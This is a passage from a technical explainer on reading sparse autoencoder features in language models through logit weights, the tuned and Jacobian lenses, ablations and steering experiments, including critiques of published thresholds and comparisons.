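An SAE feature that wrote mainly in such a direction would have logit weights near zero for every token. It would change each token's logit in proportion to the logit's existing value, which no fixed list of weights can represent. Very small logit weights and a long decoder direction would be a reason to look for this mechanism. If the SAE fixes every decoder direction at length one, the length is uninformative, but one can still compare the size of the feature's logit weights with those of other features in the same SAE.

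### The tuned lens

Since at least 2023, researchers have tried to correct the logit lens for what later layers do. That year, Belrose and colleagues introduced the *tuned lens* in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They found, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), that the logit lens favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. For each layer, the tuned lens trains a matrix $A$ and a constant vector $\mathbf{b}$ so that unembedding $A\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}$ matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

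A method can predict the model's final output well without showing what a direction does. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call the tuned lens correlational and found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer. On a question where the model must identify Mars before it can answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the model, and Mars appeared only further down the ranking.

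A further problem is that reading an early SAE feature's decoder direction through the tuned lens would give nearly the same list as its logit weights. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the model, $A$ is close to the identity and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant $\mathbf{b}$. Adding $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ to the residual stream changes the lens's output by $f_i A\,\mathbf{d}_i$, which does not include $\mathbf{b}$.

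### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues instead estimate $J$ itself. Their *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, averages it over many contexts and over the current and all later positions:

$$\bar{J}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\;t,\;t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial\mathbf{h}_{t'}}{\partial\mathbf{x}_t}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position $t$, and $\mathbf{h}_{t'}$ is the final residual stream at position $t'$. The average is taken over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the pretraining data, and gives one matrix per layer. Averaging is meant to separate what a direction generally makes the model likely to say from the direction's effect in a particular prompt.

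To compute the matrix, one runs the model on a prompt and stores the stream at every layer. One then sums a single entry of the final stream over all positions and computes the gradient of that sum with respect to the earlier streams. Averaging the gradient over source positions gives one row of each layer's matrix. One repeats this for every entry of the stream, then averages over prompts. For a stream with 4,096 entries, 1,000 prompts would take about 4 million backward passes, though software can run many of them together.

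Far fewer prompts may be enough. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a J-lens computed from 10 prompts beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more data gave modest improvements. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports a similarity of 0.987 between lenses computed from two separate samples of 25 prompts. The Hugging Face repository *Jacobian Lens* has ready-made matrices for a number of open models. However, a lens should come from the exact model under study. *Silent Dissent* (2026) therefore computed a new one for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, as the available lens came from the base model.

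To read an SAE feature, one multiplies its decoder direction by the matrix for the SAE's layer before applying the unembedding:

$$\text{J-lens weights of feature } i \;=\; W_U\,\bar{J}\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

As with logit weights, some SAEs need their layer's output matrix applied first. With $\bar{J}=I$ the formula gives the ordinary logit weights.

The two lists aren't independent, so agreement between them isn't in itself confirmation. The J-lens weights contain the logit weights as one of their terms, because the residual stream carries the feature's direction forward unchanged while the later layers add to it. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* shows how large this identity term can be. Raw J-lens directions from a randomly initialised model had a cosine of 0.509 with those of the fully trained model, but only 0.008 without the identity term. It is therefore more informative to compare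 the logit weights with $W_U(\bar{J}-I)\,\mathbf{d}_i$, which is what the later layers add on average.

The scale of the matrix matters for this subtraction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' formula averages over the target positions $t'$, but their pseudocode sums over them and averages only over source positions. If every pair of positions counts equally, the two versions differ by a constant factor, about 64.5 for prompts of 128 tokens, which doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. But the stream carries a direction unchanged only within its own position, so the identity appears at full size only in the summed version.

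A token can also rank high in the J-lens because the feature promotes it several words later, which doesn't make the logit weights wrong about the next word. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also tested a variant that covers only the current position and leaves out attention between positions, which is closer to what logit weights measure. They found fairly similar results across the variants they tried.

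### How the two lenses compare

To compare the lenses directly, the researchers wrote six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known intermediate word found in neither the prompt nor the answer. They checked how high each lens ranked that word. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step questions and word associations, and large for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and typing errors.

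A lens could rank the right word highly without finding the direction the model uses, so the paper also tests the directions by intervening on them. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either other lens. Swapping one intermediate word's direction for another's also changed the model's answer to match the new word more often with the J-lens than with the other lenses. These results support the claim that $\bar{J}$ captures something about the later layers that the identity leaves out.

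The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, though, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues consider this an advantage, because they want to find intermediate ideas rather than anticipate the output. But it is a reason not to treat the J-lens as simply a better logit lens when the goal is to learn which next word a feature makes more likely. These tests applied the lenses to whole activations, so they don't show which lens better predicts a single feature's effect.

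The researchers also compared the directions that the two lenses assign to each token. In the early layers, the two directions were nearly at right angles. Their cosine rose to about 0.7 over the next fifth or so of the model and approached 1 near the end. For a randomly chosen decoder direction, a cosine of 0.7 would give a correlation of roughly 0.7 between its logit weights and its J-lens weights, which is low enough to change many top-ten lists. But decoder directions aren't random, and a feature that closely matches one token might keep the same top entry under both lenses.

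Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, so that a normal distribution scores zero) to measure how sharply the J-lens weights of SAE features pick out a few tokens. One feature fires on phrases about numerical limits, such as "strictly positive". It scores 20.9, higher than 99.9% of features, and its top tokens are forms of "limit" in several languages. The model isn't usually about to output "limit" when the feature fires, so the J-lens weights show what the feature represents when the next word in the text wouldn't make it clear.

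Most features had low scores, including one for the variable in a loop that counts down (0.3) and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation (0.5). The top tokens for these two features were unrelated to what the features seem to represent. To separate concepts from words about to appear, the researchers set aside features whose top ten J-lens tokens included the actual next token on more than 10% of their strongest activations. The remaining features with a sharp J-lens reading never made up more than about 15% of the dictionary. So even after correcting for the later layers, a list of tokens is often the wrong way to describe a feature.

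They also measured how strongly the next MLP layer responded when given decoder directions as input. Features with the sharpest J-lens readings got the strongest responses, while the half with the least sharp readings got about the same response as random directions. This suggests that the indirect effect may be largest for features that stand for a nameable concept, which people are also most likely to interpret from a list of tokens. The measurement is approximate, because an MLP layer in a running model never receives a decoder direction alone.

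Independent tests have been less systematic. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, applied both lenses to Gemma-3-4b, an open model with 34 layers, on a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared after layer 26 with the logit lens, while "spiders" appeared at layer 21 with the J-lens and ranked first from layer 22 to 24. This agrees with Anthropic's results, but the test used one prompt, and the writer knew the answer in advance. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and left open whether small ones have the same structure. The J-lens may therefore be least dependable for models like GPT-2, which provide much of the evidence on logit weights.

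### Where the Jacobian lens falls short

In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues don't know whether the activations there contain nothing that can be put into words or whether the average Jacobian fails to capture it. Two later works suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. *R-lens* modifies the lens and reports far fewer incoherent tokens in early layers, along with some concepts that the J-lens never finds. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), which is presented as work in progress, attributes the early failure to the irregular distribution of activations and to the fact that the later layers respond nonlinearly.

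The J-lens can also show only concepts that have their own token. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", so a feature's top tokens may be fragments that a reader has to recognize. Logit weights have the same limitation. For longer words, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built a direction for each word from passages where it comes next. This *template lens* handled words of up to four tokens, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer.

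The J-lens also doesn't detect neurons that act through the final normalization. $\bar{J}$ describes changes in the final stream before normalization, so a direction that the unembedding maps to nearly zero at that point still gets weights near zero. Neither lens shows what makes a feature fire. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, another LessWrong post, calls the J-lens a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens but classes it as a method for finding a model's variables, not for finding out how the model computes them.

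The J-lens averages effects over contexts, which is its most serious limit for interpreting features. Suppose the later layer in the example responds to the feature in only half of all contexts. The total effect is +0.2 on A and +1.5 on B in those contexts, and +1 on A and 0 on B in the others. The J-lens would give +0.6 on A and +0.75 on B, which is wrong in every context. If a feature raised B by 2 in half of its contexts and lowered it by 2 in the rest, the average would be zero.

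Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, analyse this problem in general. They point out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians in it, and they show for four open models that its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, differ from those of individual prompts. They also prove that the strength of the lens's response to a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length one is a product of three factors:

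$$\lVert\bar{J}\,\mathbf{v}\rVert=a(\mathbf{v})\,\rho_\tau(\mathbf{v})\,\rho_c(\mathbf{v})$$

The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the effect on the final stream. The other two factors, $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$, lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect is similar at successive later positions, and $\rho_c$ is high if it is similar across contexts. A feature can therefore have small J-lens weights because its effect is small or because its effect varies across later positions or contexts. In the example with token A and token B, $\rho_c$ is about 0.76 if we ignore later positions.

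How much this matters for real features depends on how much $J$ varies. Oskin found that about three-quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of what it received, which suggests that a single matrix can capture much of it. The remaining quarter may still contain most of what distinguishes one prediction from another. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a compromise, the J++-lens, which sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster and combines the averages using positive or negative weights.

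For a single feature, one can also compute $J\,\mathbf{d}_i$ on individual prompts instead of using the average. This requires only the rate at which the final stream changes as the feature's direction is added, not the whole matrix, and takes about as much computation as running the model a few times. Repeating this on a hundred passages where the feature fires gives a list of total effects for each passage. If the lists are similar, their average is a fair description of the feature, but if they fall into groups, the feature needs a separate description for each kind of context.

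## Which features and layers the reading suits

Comparing direct and total effects helps little when a feature's token list makes no sense, which is true of many features. Liu and Deng counted the features with sensible lists in each layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They looked at two lists per feature, the *output list* of tokens with the highest logit weights and the *input list* of tokens whose embeddings align best with the encoder direction.

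### Three criteria for a coherent list

Liu and Deng tried 23 measures of coherence and kept three that were only moderately correlated with one another. A feature passes if it meets all three.

*Spelling similarity* compares two tokens $s$ and $t$ by the number of single-character edits $d(s,t)$ needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{similarity}(s,t)=1-\frac{d(s,t)}{\max(|s|,|t|)}$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of characters in $s$. "Freezer" and "freezing" score 0.63, while "freezer" and "ice" score 0.14. The feature's score is the average over all pairs of its top ten tokens, so it is high when most of those tokens are forms of one word.

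*Embedding similarity* is the average cosine between the embeddings of the same ten tokens. It is higher when the model treats the words as related, even if they are spelled differently.

*Entropy* measures how far the scores concentrate on a few tokens. One applies a softmax to the 100 highest scores and computes

$$H=-\sum_{v} p_v\ln p_v$$

The entropy is 0 if one token has all the weight and $\ln 100\approx 4.605$ if all 100 tokens have equal weight. Low entropy counts in a feature's favour.

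In layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, one feature that passes has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "coldest" in its list, and another has "your" in several languages. The criteria suit features like these, but they can fail others whose logit weights describe them accurately. When Liu and Deng later asked a language model to judge lists, they told it to count "red", "blue", "green" and "yellow" as coherent, but the spellings of those words have little in common. Feature 4467 in GPT-2 small, which promotes thousands of tokens without a leading space, would probably fail as well.

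### How much depends on the thresholds

None of the three measures has a natural cutoff. For the output lists, Liu and Deng took the median of each measure in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used those medians as cutoffs in every layer. For the input lists, they calibrated on an early layer instead.

By construction, half of the features in the calibration layer meet each criterion. If the criteria were independent, an eighth of those features would meet all three, and if the criteria always agreed, half would. So the finding that roughly a quarter of Gemma's features pass owes a good deal to the decision to use medians. Liu and Deng show this themselves by making all three cutoffs looser or stricter:

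| List | Model | Mean share passing, loose cutoffs (25th percentile) | Medians | Strict cutoffs (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Gemma-2-2B | 50.4% | 24.0% | 9.9% |
| Output | Gemma-2-9B | 50.5% | 25.6% | 10.0% |
| Output | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4% | 20.8% | 6.9% |
| Input | Gemma-2-2B | 48.8% | 24.7% | 2.7% |
| Input | Gemma-2-9B | 44.9% | 25.2% | 4.5% |
| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5% | 8.9% | 3.2% |

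The pattern across layers is more stable. For the output lists, the rank correlation between the layers' pass rates at any setting and their pass rates at the medians was at least 0.95. For the input lists, the lowest correlation was between 0.72 and 0.91, depending on the model. The calibration layers stayed the same throughout, so we don't know how much the choice of those layers matters.

The entropy cutoff for the input lists is also a problem. In both Gemma models it is within 0.0004 of the maximum, so a feature can pass with 100 tokens that have nearly equal scores. This is probably because the formula for the input list doesn't normalize the encoder direction, which leaves the scores small and close together. Whether a feature passes then depends partly on the length of its encoder direction, which doesn't affect which tokens top the list. This may be one reason the input profiles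 are less stable.

To check the criteria, Liu and Deng gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct the top five tokens of 1,000 passing and 1,000 failing features from each sampled layer, without saying which had passed. The model's classifications agreed well with the criteria (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But every failing feature in the sample had failed all three criteria, so the check left out features that met one or two, where disagreement is most likely.

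### The pattern across layers

In both Gemma models, the share of features with a coherent output list is high in the first layers, falls in the middle layers and rises again towards the end. The share with a coherent input list follows a very similar U-shape.

Llama-3.1-8B looks quite different. Its share of coherent output lists starts near zero and climbs to more than 50% in the last layer. Its share of coherent input lists starts high, drops quickly and is negligible after the first third of the model. The two shares cross at layer 11 of 32, where both are below 1%, so almost no feature there has a coherent list on either side, at least by these criteria.

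*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared all four pairings of the encoder or decoder direction with the embedding or unembedding matrix. It scored the resulting descriptions on how well they captured a feature's inputs, using a random sample of five features per SAE, and chose the decoder direction with the unembedding, which left out the input list. That pairing may be the best single choice on average, but it is wrong for the early layers of Llama, where features have coherent input lists and almost no coherent output lists.

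### Why tied embeddings blur the two roles

The difference between the two model families probably arises because Gemma-2 ties its embeddings, as GPT-2 does, whereas Llama-3.1-8B learns a token's input embedding $\mathbf{t}_v$ and its unembedding vector $\mathbf{u}_v$ separately.

In a tied model, a high logit weight may show only that the feature has detected the token, as with the girls' names feature in GPT-2 small. This can easily happen in Gemma, where a feature's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ tends to point in a similar direction to its encoder (even in the early layers, the average cosine is 0.55, far above chance). In an untied model, $\mathbf{t}_v\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$ can be large while $\mathbf{u}_v\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$ is close to zero. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.01 between a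 token's embedding $\mathbf{t}_v$ and its unembedding $\mathbf{u}_v$ in an untied version of OLMo-1B. This is consistent with the near absence of coherent output lists in Llama's early layers.

Arad and colleagues describe a layer 8 feature in Gemma-2 that fires on "primary" and whose top five output tokens are all forms of that word. When the researchers amplified the feature strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature promoted the word that usually follows its trigger, but its output list contained the trigger instead.

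They also measured how common this is, on 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A feature's *input score* is the share of the tokens it fires on most strongly that also appear among its top 20 tokens by logit weight. Its *output score* measures how far amplifying the feature raises the probability of tokens in that list. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and in between both scores were low. The left arm of Gemma's U therefore seems to consist mostly of features whose lists repeat the tokens they fire on, and the right arm mostly of features whose lists show the tokens they make more likely.

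The boundary isn't sharp. For a feature in layer 18 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, the list mainly contains forms of "contact", and the input score is 0.87. Amplifying the feature made the model write "lenses", a word further down the same list.

There is some evidence that the shared matrix in a tied model is mainly an unembedding, which might make logit weights safer to use there. Lopardo and colleagues compared the matrix of a tied OLMo-1B with the two matrices of the untied version, after fitting the best linear map between them. The average cosine was 0.72 with the output matrix and 0.53 with the input matrix. The two models were trained on different versions of the dataset, but a comparison of GPT-Neo (tied) and Pythia (untied) gave a similar result. They attribute the bias toward the output matrix to the start of training, when the gradients from the output side are much larger.

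This doesn't help with early features, because the same matrix still embeds the model's input, regardless of what shaped it during training. The tied OLMo's early states were a worse guide to its predictions than the untied model's were. At the input layer, the tuned lens was 9.2 bits away from the final prediction in the tied model and 7.0 bits away in the untied one. A tidy list of output tokens for an early-layer feature in a tied model is therefore weak evidence that the feature is predicting anything.

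Before using logit weights, it helps to check whether the model ties its embeddings, meaning it uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute output logits. According to Lopardo and colleagues, GPT-2 and Gemma do, while OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Llama 3 models don't. Qwen3 ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters but not in those of 8 billion or more. Much of the published work on logit weights used GPT-2 or Gemma, where the matrix's two roles are hardest to separate.

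One test that takes little compute is to run the listed tokens through the model and see whether they activate the feature. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to transcoder features with a method called WeightLens, which works through the layers in order. WeightLens projects each feature's encoder direction onto the input embeddings and keeps only tokens whose scores are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean in GPT-2, or 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. It adds the tokens that describe any earlier feature with an unusually strong connection to the current one, then runs all the candidates through the model and discards those that don't activate the feature.

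An outlier threshold is better than a top ten, though at 4 standard deviations one or two of GPT-2's tokens would still pass by chance. The run then removes the false candidates on the input side. WeightLens has no such check for the output list. Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that the tokens in that list may be noisy, and they make them an optional part of the description.

In a tied model, the same run could flag a misleading output list. If "primary" heads the list and also makes the feature fire, the list may only show what triggers the feature. The test is inconclusive, because a feature can both fire on a word and promote it. It also works only for features that respond to a token regardless of context. Golimblevskaia and colleagues accept that the other features have no stable description in terms of tokens.

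### Removing features that have a coherent list

Liu and Deng tested whether coherent output lists correspond to real effects by removing features during runs of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled eight layers per model and 100 passing features per layer. For each feature, they took the passage on which it fires most strongly, ended the passage at the token where the activation peaks, and set the feature to zero. They then recorded the change in the logit of the first token on the feature's list. For comparison, they removed a feature that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length but had failed all three criteria.

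| Model | Layer | Median logit change, coherent list | Median logit change, comparison | Pairs in which the coherent feature had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across all 16 layers, the feature with the coherent list moved the logit more than its comparison feature in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change in the logit ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for features with coherent lists and from 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features.

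The result is useful because ablation measures the total effect. If later layers usually erased what these features write, the changes would have been small. But the comparison exaggerates the contrast. Removing a feature subtracts $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ from the stream, and Liu and Deng matched the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ but not the activation $f_i$. They tested each coherent feature where its own activation peaked, while its partner only had to be active there. The token also came from the coherent feature's list, so there was no particular reason to expect the partner to affect it. A stricter test would match the activations and measure each feature on its own top token.

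Liu and Deng report the size of the changes but not their sign, and they don't compare the changes with those the logit weights predict. A later layer could have halved or reversed a feature's direct effect, and the feature would still have counted as a success.

In early layers, removing a feature can change a logit substantially but have little effect on the prediction. The median logit change in Gemma-2-9B was larger in layer 5 than in layer 20, even though early Gemma features seem mostly to recognize their input. This isn't surprising in a model with tied embeddings, because removing part of the current token's embedding lowers that token's logit even if the token was never a likely next word. The median KL divergence, which measures the effect on the whole prediction, was only 0.04 in layer 5, compared with 0.38 in layer 40. For Llama, Liu and Deng tested only layers 16 to 30, so they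 have no ablation results for the early layers where output lists are rarely coherent.

The test used one prompt per feature, the one that activates it most, and features may behave differently at ordinary activations or in other contexts. It also covered only the first token on each list. A large change for that token doesn't show that the next nine changed too, or that no token outside the list changed more, so the test can't establish that the list fully describes the feature.

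### Features that direct attention

Some features matter because they change which positions later attention heads attend to. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two earlier positions. If a feature changes the head's query so that one position's score rises by 2, that position receives 88% of the attention. The head then copies whatever is there, which may be a name in one text and a number in another, so no fixed list of tokens can describe the feature's effect. The Jacobian lens may also obscure this effect, because it corrects for depth by averaging over contexts.

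Researchers had already found single neurons that play this kind of role. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that raise or lower a head's attention to the marker at the start of the text. A head that attends only to this marker may add almost nothing to the residual stream, so these neurons can in effect switch the head off or on.

Liu and Deng looked for SAE features that direct the attention of the next layer. For head $h$, with query matrix $W_Q^h$ and key matrix $W_K^h$, they computed

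$$\mathbf{q}_i^h=W_Q^h\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{d}_i),\qquad \mathbf{k}_j^h=W_K^h\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{d}_j),\qquad s_{ij}^h=\frac{\mathbf{q}_i^h\cdot\mathbf{k}_j^h}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $\mathrm{norm}$ is the normalization that the head applies to its input and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query vector. The score $s_{ij}^h$ estimates how strongly a position with feature $i$ attends to a position with feature $j$. A softmax over all $j$ turns the scores into simulated shares of attention.

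They call a feature a *query specialist* if, in at least one head, ten features receive more than 95% of its attention. It is a *key hub* if, in at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. About 40% of features in Gemma-2-2B, 54% in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B are query specialists. Key hubs are much rarer, at 3%, 6% and 1% respectively.

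These shares also depend on the thresholds, and the simulation is artificial because every feature competes with the whole dictionary at equal strength. In a real prompt, only a few hundred features might be active, and the activations of both features multiply each score. Liu and Deng suggest that Llama's share is low partly because its SAEs have twice as many features as Gemma's, so one role may be split among several features. In their example, the two new features point the same way and have lower scores because each has a fraction of the original length. But the example omits normalization, which would restore both to full length. Splitting could lower the scores only if the new features pointed in different directions.

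The ablations are better evidence that these features affect attention. In 93% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention pattern more than removing a comparison feature did. The median ratio between the two effects, measured by KL divergence, ranged from 43 to 2,161. Removing a key hub changed the attention from later positions more than removing a comparison feature did in 88% to 98% of pairs, with median ratios of 9 to 37.

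Liu and Deng again matched the comparison features on decoder length but not on activation, so the ratios are probably inflated. The effects of key hubs are also small in absolute terms. Removing one typically changed the average attention from later positions by about a tenth of a percentage point, although attention from a few positions could have changed much more. These tests measured attention, not the model's output, so they don't show how much the redirected attention affects the next word.

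In Gemma, features take part in attention most strongly in the middle layers, where coherent token lists are least common. The number of specialist features there rises and falls every two layers, matching Gemma-2's alternation between attending to nearby text and attending to the full text. Llama doesn't alternate this way and shows no two-layer cycle, which suggests that the projections reflect real properties of the models.

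But a feature can have both roles. In most layers of Gemma and in the later layers of Llama, features with incoherent lists tend to take part in attention more, though the two groups overlap a great deal. In Llama's early layers the relation reverses, and features with coherent input lists can have the higher attention scores. The query and key projections are therefore worth checking even when a feature's list is recognizable. These projections cover only the next layer, so they miss any feature whose output attention heads first use after that layer.

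## Whether the reading predicts what an intervention does

If the tokens with a feature's highest logit weights show what the feature does, removing the feature should lower those tokens' logits, and *steering* with it (raising its activation or adding its decoder direction to the residual stream) should raise them. In their ablations, Liu and Deng checked only the top token for each feature, on one passage per feature. Other experiments compare the top tokens with the text a steered model writes, or remove the same feature in many contexts.

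### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* compares three ways of gathering evidence about a feature, which a language model then turns into a short description. MaxAct uses max-activating examples. VocabProj uses the 50 tokens with the highest logit weights and the 50 with the lowest. TokenChange runs the model on 32 random passages with the feature held at a high value, averages the change in each token's logit, and keeps the 20 tokens at either end. Because later layers respond to the intervention, TokenChange measures the feature's total effect on the logits, while VocabProj measures only its direct effect.

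The researchers scored the descriptions on two tests. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. For the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature at four strengths and let it continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". They did the same with two random features, then used a language model as a judge to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description. The description passed if the judge picked the feature's own set, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

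The tests used SAE features drawn at random from every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 small, plus MLP neurons from an instruction-tuned Llama. MaxAct generally scored highest on the input test. VocabProj and TokenChange did better on the output test, often by wide margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of information gave better results on both tests than any one of them, with a gain of 6% to 10% over the best single method for Gemma-2. The exception was on the Llama neurons, where a more elaborate version of MaxAct, which writes several descriptions and keeps the best, scored highest on the input test.

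Logit weights help predict what steering does, and they add information that activating examples leave out. But the output test is lenient. A description only has to fit the steered text better than it fits text from two unrelated features, so a list of tokens can pass if its theme is right, even if steering leaves most of its tokens unaffected. Even so, scores reached only about 66% for residual stream features and 45% to 50% for MLP features. A judge that recognized the right text about half the time, and otherwise guessed among the three at random, would score about 66%. VocabProj did worst in early layers and improved with depth.

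The researchers also compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma features. The two were similar for 41 features. For 23, VocabProj gave a broader version of the same concept, and for another 23 the two descriptions made sense only together. The paper's main example of this is a feature that fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "bidding war" and "trade war". The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. The comparison covered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

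In another experiment, the researchers used the output lists to look for inputs that activate features. They took 1,850 Gemma-2-2B features that Neuronpedia lists as never firing and built 1,600 prompts for each one from its VocabProj and TokenChange results. Of these features, 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLP fired on at least one prompt, and a start-of-text marker followed by a single token was usually enough. Logit weights are useful here because these features have no known activating examples. The result is weaker evidence that the lists identify the triggers, because each feature had 1,600 chances to fire. Prompts made from random tokens would show how many features fire without guidance from the lists.

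### Input and output scores

The input and output scores that Arad and colleagues use have exact formulas. If $L_i$ is the feature's list of top 20 tokens and $T_i$ is the set of tokens on which it fires most strongly in 20 to 100 sentences, the input score is

$$S_{\text{in}}=\frac{|T_i\cap L_i|}{|T_i|}$$

For the output score, they gave the model the prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature there. They then found the token on the list that the model ranked highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the score is

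$$S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{original}},\qquad P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{V}\Big)\,p$$

The rank makes little difference in practice. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a token in 1,000th place still gets a factor of 0.996. The output score is therefore close to the rise in probability of one listed token after one short prompt, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the other 19 tokens changed in probability.

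Few features had both high input and high output scores. Arad and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other for 2,600 features in Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 in Gemma-2-9B, and most points lay near one of the axes. The exceptions tend to promote words that follow their trigger. A feature whose list begins with forms of "have" made the model write "been", and one for "long" made it write "term". Both words are on the features' lists, but not at the top. Using statistics on which words occur together, Arad and colleagues found that features with an input score of at least 0.1, whatever their output score, tended to produce words that often accompany their top token.

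The output score covers only the listed tokens, so it can miss a feature that strongly promotes something else. The "primary" feature from the previous section promotes "school", but its output score was only 0.000005, presumably because "school" isn't among its top 20 tokens. The "contact" feature also promotes a common companion of its trigger, "lenses", but that token is on its list, and it scored 0.215. A low output score therefore means that the list didn't predict the effect, and the feature may still have a large one. TokenChange would be better at finding such cases because it covers the whole vocabulary.

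Arad and colleagues use the score mainly to choose features for steering. They steered with each feature on 50 prompts and counted how many listed tokens appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no gain. Part of the improvement comes from depth, since features in later layers averaged about 0.8 without filtering. The measure is also partly circular, because it counts the same 20 tokens that define the output score.

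Their test on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, avoids this circularity. It pairs features with written concepts, and a language model judges whether the steered text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The table gives the averages for an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
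| SAE features, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, which is roughly right against AxBench's published figures. Filtering multiplied the score from their own unfiltered run by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that their unfiltered results differ from AxBench's because of the choice of instructions or an unstable judge. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features failed the filter, while the averages for other methods cover every concept. Still, filtering improved a score that doesn't use the list of tokens, so whether a feature moves its listed tokens is some evidence of whether it can steer the model towards a concept.

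### Steering beyond the natural range

Steering can confirm a list that is wrong about the feature's ordinary role. Let $f$ be the activation that the researcher sets, and $\mathbf{r}(f)$ the sum of everything that later layers add to the stream. The final stream is then

$$\mathbf{h}(f)=\mathbf{x}+f\,\mathbf{d}_i+\mathbf{r}(f)$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the stream without the feature. Each later layer normalizes its input before using it, so there is a limit to how much it can add, however large $f$ becomes. The term $f\,\mathbf{d}_i$ has no such limit. With strong enough steering, $\mathbf{h}$ points almost exactly along $\mathbf{d}_i$, and the model ranks tokens by the feature's logit weights. Any residual stream feature will promote its listed tokens eventually.

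In the earlier example with tokens A and B, the feature added 1 to A's logit for each unit of activation, while a later layer subtracted 0.8 from A and added 1.5 to B. Suppose that the later layer stops increasing its response once the activation reaches 2, and ignore the final normalization:

| Activation | Total effect on A | Total effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| 2 | +0.4 | +3.0 |
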